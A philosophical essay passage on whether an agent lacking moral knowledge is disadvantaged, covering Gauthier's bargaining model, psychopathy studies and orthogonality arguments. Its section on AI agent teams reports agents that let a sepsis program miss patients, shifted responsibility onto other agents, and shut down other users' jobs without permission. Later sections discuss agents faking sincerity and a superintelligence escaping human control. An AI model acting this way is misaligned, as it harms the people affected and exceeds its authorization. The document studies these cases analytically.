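Moral knowledge might be more useful to agents that have nothing else in common. Suppose two travelers from countries with no contact and no shared customs meet at a well and must divide the water without talking. If there is one right way to divide it, and each knows it and expects the other to know it, they can both choose it, much as two mathematicians told to name the same prime number might both say 2. A pure predictor would lack this clue. But the clue helps only if the right division stands out more than an equal split and each traveler expects the other to see it that way. A pure predictor could also use anything it knew about the other traveler's opinions. So the advantage seems limited to first meetings between strangers who know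 the moral facts and very little about each other.

Coordination can also require agents to do different things, and thinking alike is then a problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put AI agents in groups of nine that could complete up to eight jobs if the agents divided their requests well. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, the average fell to 5.12, but when each saw a different number, it rose to 7.25. The two conditions with numbers used the same set of instructions and differed only in how the researchers assigned them to groups. Agents requested the resource labeled A about equally often in both. Gemini also improved with different numbers, but a third model, Haiku, chose A whatever its instructions were. The agents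 that improved did so because of arbitrary numbers, which have no moral significance.

### Agreements that it would pay to break

A driver who ignores the custom of keeping left risks his own cart, but a merchant who breaks a promise may gain from it. In Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a character called the Foole accepts that making agreements is sensible, but asks why he should keep one when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes answers that people who know he thinks like this won't make agreements with him. David Gauthier developed this answer into a theory of morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's main argument is that it is rational to become disposed to treat similarly disposed people morally, because this disposition brings the best results one can get in dealing with them, and that once one has the disposition, it is rational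 to act on it.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agents, which we can call keepers and defectors. A keeper keeps an agreement when it believes it is dealing with another keeper. A defector breaks an agreement whenever it gains by doing so. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell which kind they are with reasonable accuracy but not with certainty.

The payoffs run from 0 to 1. An agent gets 1 for exploiting a partner who cooperates, and the partner gets 0. Each gets u″ if both cooperate and a smaller amount, u′, if both defect. Let r be the share of keepers in the population. When two keepers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise they both defect. When a keeper meets a defector, the defector exploits it with probability q, and otherwise they both defect. The average payoffs are then

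keeper: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

defector: u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Both kinds of agents can count on u′, which is what they would get if nobody ever cooperated. The keeper gains when it cooperates with other keepers and loses when a defector fools it. The defector gains whenever it fools a keeper. Keeping agreements therefore pays better when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The ratio p/q on the left measures how well keepers can tell other keepers from defectors. The first term on the right is the temptation to cheat. It is an agent's gain from exploiting someone divided by its gain from cooperating, both measured relative to mutual defection. The second term accounts for the danger from defectors. It is the number of defectors per keeper, (1 − r)/r, multiplied by the loss a keeper suffers when a defector fools it, again divided by the gain from cooperating.

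If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the first term is 2. When half the population are keepers, the second term is 1, so p/q has to be more than 3. If two keepers recognize each other 80% of the time and a defector fools a keeper 20% of the time, the ratio is 4. Keepers then average about 0.43 and defectors 0.40. The required ratio depends heavily on how many keepers there are:

| Share of keepers in the population | Keeping agreements pays if p/q is more than |
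|---|---|
| 90% | about 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

If keepers couldn't tell other keepers from defectors at all, p and q would be equal and their ratio would be 1. Keeping agreements would then never be advantageous, because the temptation term is always greater than 1. Gauthier also accepts that being a keeper brings no advantage in a world of defectors.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994), Franssen improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when one keeper trusts another who has mistaken it for a defector. But he argues that even the improved version works only for a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing whether to be a keeper or a defector, the newcomer can't treat the share of keepers as fixed. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) discusses another common doubt,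 about whether an agent that cares only about achieving its goals would ever adopt a disposition that restricts its later choices. Gauthier doesn't explain how it would.

This is a problem for premise 1. A defector that predicts everyone's behavior perfectly will foresee each refusal to deal with it, but may still be worse off than a keeper whose predictions are mediocre. Planning to behave well whenever it is watched won't help, because its partners are responding to what it would do unobserved. The premise can survive only if acting on one's predictions includes changing oneself. An agent that foresees that people will deal only with keepers would then have to become one.

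But none of the quantities in Gauthier's condition measures moral knowledge. Suppose two optimizers have the same goal, and one knows the moral facts but is unmoved by them, while the other doesn't know them. If both are defectors, keepers will avoid both. If both become keepers and others can recognize this equally easily, they will do equally well.

### What counts as a fair deal

Gauthier's keepers cooperate only on terms that are close to fair, so they have to be able to tell which terms those are. Gauthier thinks rational bargaining determines what is fair, in which case a keeper wouldn't need moral knowledge to identify those terms.

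Suppose the merchant and the baker can save money by sharing a barge. The most he could gain is $800, if she gained nothing, and the most she could gain is $400, if he gained nothing. They can divide the savings anywhere between these extremes, and every $2 he gives up brings her $1. Gauthier measures how much each side concedes by

(claim − outcome) / (claim − starting point),

where the claim is the most that side could get and the starting point is what it has without a deal. He thinks rational bargainers will choose the outcome that makes the largest such concession as small as possible. In this case he gains $400 and she gains $200, so that each concedes half. The merchant's agent could work this out from what each of them has to gain.

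For Gauthier, moral principles are the constraints that rational bargainers would accept in this way. If he is right, an agent that can calculate the terms already knows much of what morality requires, even if it doesn't think of it as morality. But many people think his theory leaves out too much. The orphans in the ruler's provinces have nothing to offer, so nobody has a reason to bargain with them. An agent could be completely fair to all its trading partners and still treat the orphans terribly, so knowing how to keep agreements doesn't seem to be all there is to knowing right from wrong.

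### Showing that one keeps one's word

The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions give people what Gauthier's argument requires. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a friend is less likely to do it, even when the friend would never find out. If her feelings also show in her face and voice, other people can tell that she is trustworthy. The feelings can then benefit her overall, although they sometimes cost her money. She didn't have to choose this disposition, so Frank's account also provides the mechanism that Gauthier's lacks.

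The signs are informative only because they are hard to fake. In the example where half the population are keepers, if defectors learn to look sincere and fool keepers 40% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio p/q falls from 4 to 2, below the threshold of 3. Defectors then average about 0.47 and keepers 0.40. A few skilled impostors may do well, but if many agents learn to fake sincerity, honesty becomes the worse strategy, and the impostors gradually have fewer honest people to fool until none are left.

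An emotion can make someone trustworthy without tracking moral facts. A gang can rely on a smuggler who would feel sick with guilt if he betrayed it. The mourning villagers may feel real shame after saying a dead man's name, even if saying it isn't wrong. An observer can learn from a blush what someone will be reluctant to do, and sometimes what she believes she ought not to do, but not whether her belief is true.

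A machine without feelings can't sincerely show emotion, as people do when they blush, and this could be a handicap with people who rely on faces and voices. A machine that had learned moral facts from others but felt nothing about them would have the same problem. A machine might earn trust in other ways, such as by building a long record of fair dealing or putting down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. It might also be able to show its partners how it makes decisions, which a human being can't do.

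Bostrom discusses this possibility under the heading of social signaling. An agent normally has a reason to keep its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. But when others can perceive its goals, it may benefit from changing them. Bostrom imagines agents that can freely change their own goals in full view of each other, and suggests that they could use this ability to enforce deals. He also points out that other agents may simply prefer an agent to have certain goals, which gives it a reason to adopt those goals or, if it wants to frustrate those agents, to avoid them.

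Breaking his promise to the bakery would leave the merchant $3,000 better off. If his agent had honoring commitments as a final goal, it would keep the promise, and the merchant would forgo that money. The goal would pay for itself if it attracted more than $3,000 in trade from customers who would otherwise have bought their flour elsewhere. The agent would have to actually adopt the goal, at least if customers could detect a pretense. It would then keep promises even when that was bad for the merchant.

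The agent can carry out this plan without knowing that breaking promises is wrong. It has to predict which goal will reassure customers, install that goal, and understand what counts as keeping a promise. A machine that couldn't alter its own goals, or couldn't prove what they are, would lose business, but an otherwise identical machine with moral knowledge would lose just as much.

### Would anyone insist on moral knowledge?

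The bakery's lawyer might have a sensible reason for refusing to deal with any agent that didn't know that breaking promises is wrong. Agreements never cover everything. If a drought halves the harvest, the baker's contract may specify the price of flour but not whether she gets any. An agent that merely sticks to the wording would not reassure her, because she would like a partner who understands what promises are for.

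The merchant's agent could offer her something better than following the wording. It could adopt the goal of doing whatever she would regard as keeping faith with her if she knew all the facts and had thought it over. This would only require it to predict her judgments. She might even prefer this agent to one with moral knowledge, which could conclude that hungry families in the port had a stronger claim to the flour.

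Sometimes, though, people want more from an agent than conduct they would approve of. Suppose the hill town needs a guardian for its orphans. The councilors know that their decent grandparents treated orphans in ways that now horrify everyone, and they suspect they have blind spots too. They want a guardian that will do right by the children even if the whole town is mistaken, so they have a reason to look for moral knowledge itself.

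But the councilors wouldn't hire an optimizer that knew what the orphans were owed and didn't care. They need a guardian that also has doing right as a final goal. An optimizer with moral knowledge could adopt that goal to get the job, and would know how to pursue it. A pure predictor could adopt the goal in name, but wouldn't know what it required, so it can't commit itself in the same way. This is a counterexample to the claim that moral ignorance doesn't disadvantage a capable optimizer, if there are employers like these councilors and they can tell which applicant is which.

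The councilors would find it very hard to tell which guardian had moral knowledge. The pure predictor could offer to do whatever the townspeople would think right after as much reflection as they liked. In most cases, the two guardians would probably treat the children the same way. They would differ where the town's considered opinion was wrong, and there the councilors would think the guardian with moral knowledge was mistaken. If they judged the applicants by their past decisions, they might well hire the pure predictor. To choose correctly, they would need a way to recognize moral knowledge without relying on their own moral opinions, and nobody has one.

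They might find one someday, perhaps by examining how the applicants make decisions. Until then, moral ignorance will rarely keep an agent from getting a job of this kind, although it could do the orphans a good deal of harm.

### Living off a community and building one

This suggests that an agent can get along with cooperative people by making itself reliable. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that creating a cooperative community takes more than cleverness. He accepts that people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who tend to be cynical and manipulative, can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. But they depend on a community that other people have built. He distinguishes the ability to exploit a group that shares knowledge from the ability to build and sustain one that learns as much as possible. He thinks the second ability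 is closer to the ultimate goal of artificial intelligence research.

Railton's evidence includes trust games, in which a player can typically send money to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. A stranger who cares only about money keeps all of it, so a player who expects this sends nothing. Railton reports that people who score high on measures of Machiavellianism are more likely to adopt this "economically rational" strategy, and that it isn't the predominant strategy in any known human community. The communities that are best at working together to increase their abilities are the furthest from it. He compares self-driving cars that share what they learn about unusual situations on the road with cars that each keep the data for their own advantage. The cars that share would learn to drive safely much faster.

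Gauthier's model shows the same dependence. A defector gains rq(1 − u′) more than it would from mutual defection, so this gain shrinks as r, the share of keepers, falls. With the payoffs above and q at 20%, the gain is about 0.067 when half the population are keepers but only 0.013 when a tenth are.

So many goals would be out of reach for a population of defectors, and an optimizer with one of those goals would have to help build a more cooperative one. It is less clear that the optimizer would need moral knowledge to do this. High scorers on Machiavellianism may know what they owe to a stranger who trusted them and keep the money anyway. Their behavior alone doesn't show whether they lack moral knowledge or only the motivation to act on it, and the same is true of psychopaths who defect in such games.

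Railton also thinks artificial agents could negotiate terms of cooperation with us, and restrain themselves for mutual benefit, without experiences or emotions like ours. This concession helps the pure predictor. Loyalty, guilt and forgiveness greatly improve how humans live together under norms, but on his account an agent could manage without them if it could regulate its own behavior, represent what others want and know, and form conventions and agreements. Corporations and governments have no feelings or unified consciousness, but they make contracts, hold themselves to norms and check whether others comply. We have learned to negotiate with them, though Railton calls this a work in progress.

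He says something similar about empathy. An artificial system could simulate another person's state of mind without reliving it, by modeling that state from the person's behavior and giving weight to the person's goals for their own sake when comparing plans. A pure predictor already does the modeling. Giving other people's goals weight for their own sake would change the system's own goals, and could easily make it better to live alongside.

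The agent might also stop being a pure predictor. Railton uses "sensitivity to ethical concerns" to mean a reliable ability to detect ethically relevant features, such as harm, and respond to them appropriately. An agent that kept track of everyone's interests and gave them due weight would have much of this sensitivity. A naturalist could say that it had moral knowledge, and a non-naturalist could say that it had only learned to act as if it did, but they would agree about how well it got along with others. Railton also suggests that moral and general learning have a common root, which bears on whether a very capable agent could stay morally ignorant.

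### Teams of AI agents

Early research on how AI agents work together has had mixed results. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together do worse than one alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents also behave less responsibly in a team. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. They couldn't do both, so they had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

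The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

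Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. Some treated the problem as another agent's job. Whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. This explanation fitted the news task less well. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down what a safe system had to do.

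The experiment doesn't test moral knowledge, because the single agent and the team members ran the same model. If the model knew that it was wrong to let patients die to save money, it presumably knew this in both conditions. But the result suggests that agents can share whatever moral knowledge they have and still fail to act on it together. They did better when they also knew whose job it was, which a convention can settle.

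The agents in those teams all had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to the situation of the merchant and the baker. They ran 77 scenarios in which the users had to share something limited, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, they achieved 30% of the best possible result if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. The coordinator achieved 64%. With some models, many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

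Many failures had mundane causes. In one setting, agents placed group orders or booked trips together, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that finalized the order or booking had nearly always been sent the request, but it had the message in front of it only about half to two-thirds of the time. When the scenarios that Opus 5 teams had failed were rerun, the teams honored the request 46% of the time, and 73% of the time when the software made the agent read its messages before finalizing. In another setting, programmers' agents competed to get their changes into a shared codebase before a deadline. Once everyone knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did better than the coordinator, even without a leader. The order would have worked even if it were unfair, because it only had to be common knowledge.

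When agents in this study shared the computing budget, those running GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, which looks like a moral failing. Opus 5 agents never did this. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall than runs of the same scenario without it. This study doesn't test moral knowledge either, because an agent that left another user's job alone may have known that stopping it would be wrong, or may only have predicted that the user would complain.

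## What psychopathy shows about moral knowledge and social skill

The psychopath is the nearest human case to an agent without moral knowledge, and has a reputation for understanding other people's feelings without sharing them. Experiments with AI agents can't yet show how such an agent would get along with people, because nobody knows which AI systems lack moral knowledge. If psychopaths are bad at predicting moral judgments, or keep failing in their dealings with people, an AI that predicts moral judgments without knowing moral facts might have the same trouble.

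### How psychologists identify psychopaths

Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* describes psychopathy as a combination of callousness, little capacity for remorse, superficial charm, proneness to boredom and poor control over behavior. The modern idea comes from the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, Cleckley's list of characteristics also included failing to learn from punishment and failing to plan ahead.

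Clinicians usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. They use an interview and the person's records to give each of twenty items a score of 0, 1 or 2. Some items concern manner and feelings, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse, and others concern an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Hare's threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40, though some researchers use a lower one. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* puts the incidence of psychopathy in the general population at 1%.

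To reach 30 points, a person has to score on at least fifteen of the twenty items. A remorseless liar who was patient, worked hard and had never been in trouble would probably fall short. So the people psychologists study as psychopaths tend to lack self-control as well as sympathy, which makes it hard to tell which deficit causes their problems.

### Do psychopaths know what others judge wrong?

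Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even then. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second kind moral. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders and found that the psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser give the example that a psychopath will typically say wearing pajamas to a restaurant is as forbidden as hitting the waiter for no reason.

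Blair thought that people learn moral rules partly through other people's distress. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, a child who hits someone sees the victim's distress, finds it unpleasant, and comes to think of hitting as bad. Psychopaths have great difficulty learning this way. If moral knowledge depends on such learning, Blair's account supports something like the sympathy requirement.

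But Blair's result is strange, because psychopaths who thought moral rules were mere conventions should have said that the authorities could suspend any of them, and these men tended to say that the authorities could suspend no rule, moral or conventional. Blair suggested that the men, who were locked up, wanted to look reformed. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the same answers could mean that psychopaths think all rules are moral. Cima and colleagues add that the test used stories designed for children, and that young psychopaths make the opposite mistake, calling most acts permissible.

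In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the test so that prisoners could gain nothing by condemning everything. They gave 109 offenders a list of bad acts, told them that half the acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to sort the acts into two groups. IQ predicted how well an offender sorted the acts, but total psychopathy score did not. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

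Levy objects that Blair had asked offenders for their own opinions, whereas under the new instructions they in effect had to report what most people would say. An anthropologist could do that for a village whose morality she rejected. The offenders also knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier. A man who saw no moral difference among sixteen acts could still pick out the eight that seem to upset people most. Levy thinks that psychopaths may have learned how other people use moral words without believing the judgments they repeat. He predicts that if they had no reason to make a good impression, they would deny that some moral rules bind them.

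This is a good objection to treating the result as evidence of moral knowledge, but it makes the study a better test of premise 2 of the no-cost argument, which concerns only prediction. Offenders with high psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others, and Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance. We would expect roughly this if people can work out the pattern of moral opinion by reasoning.

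One finding is less favorable to premise 2. Offenders who scored high on the checklist's emotional items did somewhat worse. Levy suggests that when people can't work out an answer, they fall back on their own reactions, which help less if they feel little for victims. So sympathy may be a useful shortcut for predicting moral judgments, as it might be for a toddler learning the word "cruel".

Asking some people for their own verdict and others for society's separates the two kinds of knowledge more directly. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that did this with American online workers who varied in psychopathic traits. The results suggested that people with more of these traits differ from others in both their personal standards and their understanding of society's standards. If so, their knowledge of moral judgments is imperfect too. But the participants were online workers, and most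 people with some psychopathic traits are not psychopaths.

### Do they share other people's verdicts?

Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In one dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by flipping a switch that sends it towards one person. In another, you have to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than with their own hands, and the groups did not differ significantly. The psychopaths did seem emotionally unresponsive. In a stressful test, their cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly, while the other men's did. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right or wrong but don't care.

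The experiment doesn't show quite that much. It included only fourteen psychopaths, so it would probably have missed a small or moderate difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming someone to help others, the psychopaths were 20% to 40% more willing to do the harm. A psychopath who had merely learned how people usually answer such dilemmas could also have given the same answers as everyone else. The researchers tried to guard against lying by also asking how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, but a liar would know the expected answers to those questions too.

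The researchers had also asked the men what they would do, and people can do what they think is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study that asked 102 students both whether they would sacrifice someone for the greater good and whether doing so was acceptable. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. This fits the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, though the participants were students, not offenders.

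Larger reviews suggest that psychopaths' moral judgments are only slightly unusual. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although that gap could be due to chance. The review may provide little evidence about severe psychopathy, since fewer than one in ten participants came from forensic settings such as prisons.

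Atypical moral judgments aren't necessarily mistaken. In the studies that used dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of atypical judgment. Utilitarians think this is often the right choice. If they are correct, people with psychopathic traits judge these cases slightly more accurately than everyone else.

A small average difference could also hide larger differences on particular topics. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that 20 psychopaths judged accidental harms to be more permissible than 25 other offenders did. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with high psychopathy scores condemned physical harm as much as others did but saw no moral difference between threatening someone and doing something harmless. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that four groups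 of items on Hare's checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, so their effects may partly cancel out in the total score.

A merchant with these gaps would know the town would condemn him for having the baker beaten. He might not foresee how angry people would be if his clerk frightened her as a joke or accidentally ruined her flour. But he could learn to expect their anger after seeing it a few times, even if he never understood why they minded.

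In *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016), the philosopher Victor Kumar concludes that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. This seems to fit the mixed evidence best. It also makes psychopaths poor stand-ins for a pure predictor, which has no moral knowledge. A psychopath may use some moral knowledge to charm someone, and his social failures may have causes other than a lack of it.

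### Short-term success and long-term failure

Psychopaths can apparently persuade people whose job is to judge character. Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime profiles and conditional release performance of psychopathic and non-psychopathic sexual offenders*, studied the files of 310 men in Canadian prisons. The psychopaths were about two and a half times as likely as the others to win conditional release, despite their worse criminal records. We can't tell from the files how much of this was due to charm. But parole boards have training, written records and good reason to be suspicious, so they should be harder to fool than most people.

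However, many psychopaths who win release soon lose their freedom again. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* says that psychopathic offenders are more than twice as likely as other offenders to reoffend.

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma show a similar contrast. In this two-player game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The title of a paper by Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008) gives its result: *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*. Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural correlates of social cooperation and non-cooperation as a function of psychopathy*, found a disadvantage. People with more psychopathic traits defected more often, were less likely to keep cooperating once both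 players had started to, and more often had a partner defect when they did cooperate.

A laboratory game usually ends before a bad reputation can do much harm. Suppose the merchant can cheat a customer out of $900 today or deal with her fairly and earn $100 a month. After six months, fair dealing has earned him only $600, so cheating still looks better. An hour-long game measures something like this early period. After two years, fair dealing has earned him $2,400, and he has also kept the customers she would have warned.

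Railton therefore rejects the popular picture of the psychopath as a model of rationality and control. He cites research showing that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harmful outcomes, including harm to themselves. These deficits help explain why they have trouble keeping to long-term goals and plans, and why their relationships don't last.

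This research may exaggerate how badly psychopaths do, because much of it takes place in prisons, and a callous person who plans well is more likely to stay out of prison. Cima and colleagues mention research on psychopaths outside prison, whose moral judgments were no different from a control group's. But that research covered their judgments and brain activity, not how well they managed their careers or friendships.

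### Lack of sympathy or lack of self-control?

Railton takes psychopaths' difficulties as suggestive evidence that moral competence and general problem-solving ability are linked. If psychopaths plan badly because they are unresponsive to other people, an optimizer with the same lack might plan badly too. But poor self-control might instead cause both the bad planning and the harm to others. An impulsive person hurts others and ruins his own plans because he doesn't stop to think. If that is the explanation, an optimizer that was never impulsive would have neither problem.

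The way clinicians diagnose psychopathy could produce a link between callousness and bad planning even if sympathy and self-control were unrelated. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have little sympathy, 1,000 have poor self-control, and the two traits are unrelated. About 100 people, or 1% of the town, will then have both. If clinicians call only these people psychopaths, every psychopath will have poor self-control. But only about 100 of the 1,000 people with little sympathy will have poor self-control, which is the same proportion as in the rest of the town. A researcher who compared the psychopaths with their neighbors would find a strong link between callousness and bad planning that came entirely from the definition.

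The two traits are probably related, and psychologists have proposed several reasons why. *Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience in Disinhibitory Psychopathology* treats selective attention as a common mechanism for regulating emotions, thoughts and behavior. If this is right, narrow attention could make a thief both callous and easy to catch, because while he is intent on a cash box he may notice neither the shopkeeper's terror nor the policeman at the door.

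*Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (2005) reviews four explanations of psychopathy. The first three are a problem in the frontal lobes, which are important for planning and self-control; difficulty in shifting attention away from a current goal; and a weak capacity for fear. Any of these three could make someone reckless with his own future as well as with other people. The fourth is a fault in a mechanism that normally makes people stop attacking when they see a victim's distress. This fault could explain a psychopath's violence but not why he fails to pay his rent.

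Levy suggests another possible common cause: psychopaths have trouble with "mental time travel", the ability to imagine one's own past and future. He argues that they therefore don't fully understand what it is to harm a person. Someone who can hardly picture his own life next year may not grasp what he takes from a baker when he ruins her plans for the bakery. He will also plan poorly for himself. But an optimizer has to represent possible futures to plan at all, so it wouldn't share this weakness. It could know exactly how the baker's plans would fail and how much she would mind, even if it gave her disappointment no weight.

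Lane (2016), in *Empirical psychology and its effect on natural moral realism*, uses Blair's work to argue that an emotional deficit, not a rational one, prevents psychopaths from making genuine moral judgments. This would bring psychopaths closer to the pure predictor, since someone could reason well and still be unable to judge anything to be wrong. However, the forced-choice study makes it less certain that psychopaths confuse moral rules with conventional ones, and a psychopath who plans badly is a poor example of intact reasoning.

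### Findings that would separate the two explanations

Researchers could learn more by studying people who have only one of the two deficits. The explanations predict different results:

| Whom researchers would study | If a lack of sympathy itself damages planning | If poor self-control causes both problems |
|---|---|---|
| Callous people with good self-control | They plan worse than sympathetic people with equal self-control | They plan equally well |
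| Sympathetic people with poor self-control | They plan better than psychopaths do | They plan about as badly as psychopaths do |
| Psychopaths whose attention and impulse control improve with training | They still plan badly if they remain callous | They plan much better, even if they remain callous |

To make the first two comparisons, researchers would have to score callousness and impulsivity separately and recruit people from outside prisons. They would also have to match the groups for intelligence, because it had a large effect in the forced-choice study. They would need to follow people for years, recording debts, lost jobs, broken partnerships and similar outcomes, because a callous person who does well in a short experiment might still do badly over a long career.

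The forced-choice study comes closest to such a test because it examined the parts of the checklist separately. But it measured how well offenders sorted wrongful acts and didn't test how well they planned or cooperated. It gives some reason to think that a lack of feeling makes moral judgments harder to predict, but hardly any to think that it makes someone worse at practical tasks such as keeping to a budget.

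Training might affect sympathy as well as self-control. Someone who learned to attend to more than his immediate goal might start to notice other people's distress and care about it. If his social life then improved, researchers would have to find out whether he treated people better because he cared about them or because he had become better at foreseeing the consequences.

If callous people turned out to plan badly even when they have excellent self-control, that would support Railton's reading for humans, but it might not apply to machines. People rely partly on feelings to plan. For example, someone who dreads being in debt next winter is more likely to save in the summer. If psychopaths feel too little dread as well as too little sympathy, they may lack something that human planning depends on. An optimizer could calculate the cost of the debt and save without feeling any dread.

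The finding would also concern sympathy, which is not the same as moral knowledge, so it wouldn't directly test the no-cost claim.

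## Whether so capable an agent could remain morally ignorant

The flour merchant's agent is ignorant of right and wrong only because the story makes it so. A real agent that could predict everyone in town would probably have read a lot of moral philosophy, and it would be better than the townspeople at most kinds of thinking. So even if moral ignorance put such an agent at no disadvantage, it might not stay ignorant for long.

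### Could a clever agent fail to question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an agent clever enough to escape human control would also be clever enough to reconsider what it wants. They examine a common argument that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, which rests on the premises that humans could not control a superintelligence and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises, but think that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. People expect to lose control because they imagine an agent with general intelligence like ours, only much more of it. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

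Giving "intelligence" a single meaning leads to a dilemma. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People sometimes think about their goals and change them, and an agent that surpasses people at nearly everything should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why humans would lose control. A chess program can beat anyone, but it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it could win more games if it had more electricity, or if its opponents were dead.

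Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. A foot soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, while a general may see that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. If a program can widen its frame enough to think about electricity, Müller and Cannon see no reason it would stop before asking whether winning at chess is worth doing.

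These examples don't quite show an agent coming to question its only goal. The general still wants to win the war, and taking a wider view just gives her more ways to do it. The adult cared about the child's enjoyment before they sat down to play. A program that cared only about chess would have no other goal like these.

### Ten thoughts for a Go program

To show how arbitrary the usual picture of superintelligence is, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about superintelligence expect it to realize that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently don't expect it to have any of ten other thoughts that Müller and Cannon list, such as that keeping a promise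 is better than breaking it.

A pure predictor could believe at least part of each of the ten. Some include ordinary facts, and it can turn any moral claim into a report of human opinion by adding "people think".

| Thought | What a pure predictor could believe | What it would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Winning by superior play is more honorable than winning by bribery | People admire good players and despise cheats | Whether it is more honorable |
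| I am responsible for my actions | My actions have effects, and people will blame me for them | Whether I deserve the blame |
| World domination may cause suffering and violate rights | People would suffer and say I had violated their rights | Whether they have those rights |
| Killing all humans has negative utility | It would end all human happiness, and people think that would be terrible | Whether it would be terrible |
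| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it | People think so and prefer partners who keep promises | Whether it is better |
| Stabbing people hurts them, so I should avoid it | It hurts them, and people think I should avoid it | Whether their pain is a reason to avoid it |
| Some things are more important than my winning at Go | Nearly everyone thinks so | Whether anything is |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | An agent with inconsistent goals undoes its own work | Perhaps nothing |
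| Some goals are better than others | People think so, and some intermediate goals lead to more wins | Whether some final goals are better |
| More overall utility is better than less | Many people think so | Whether it is better |

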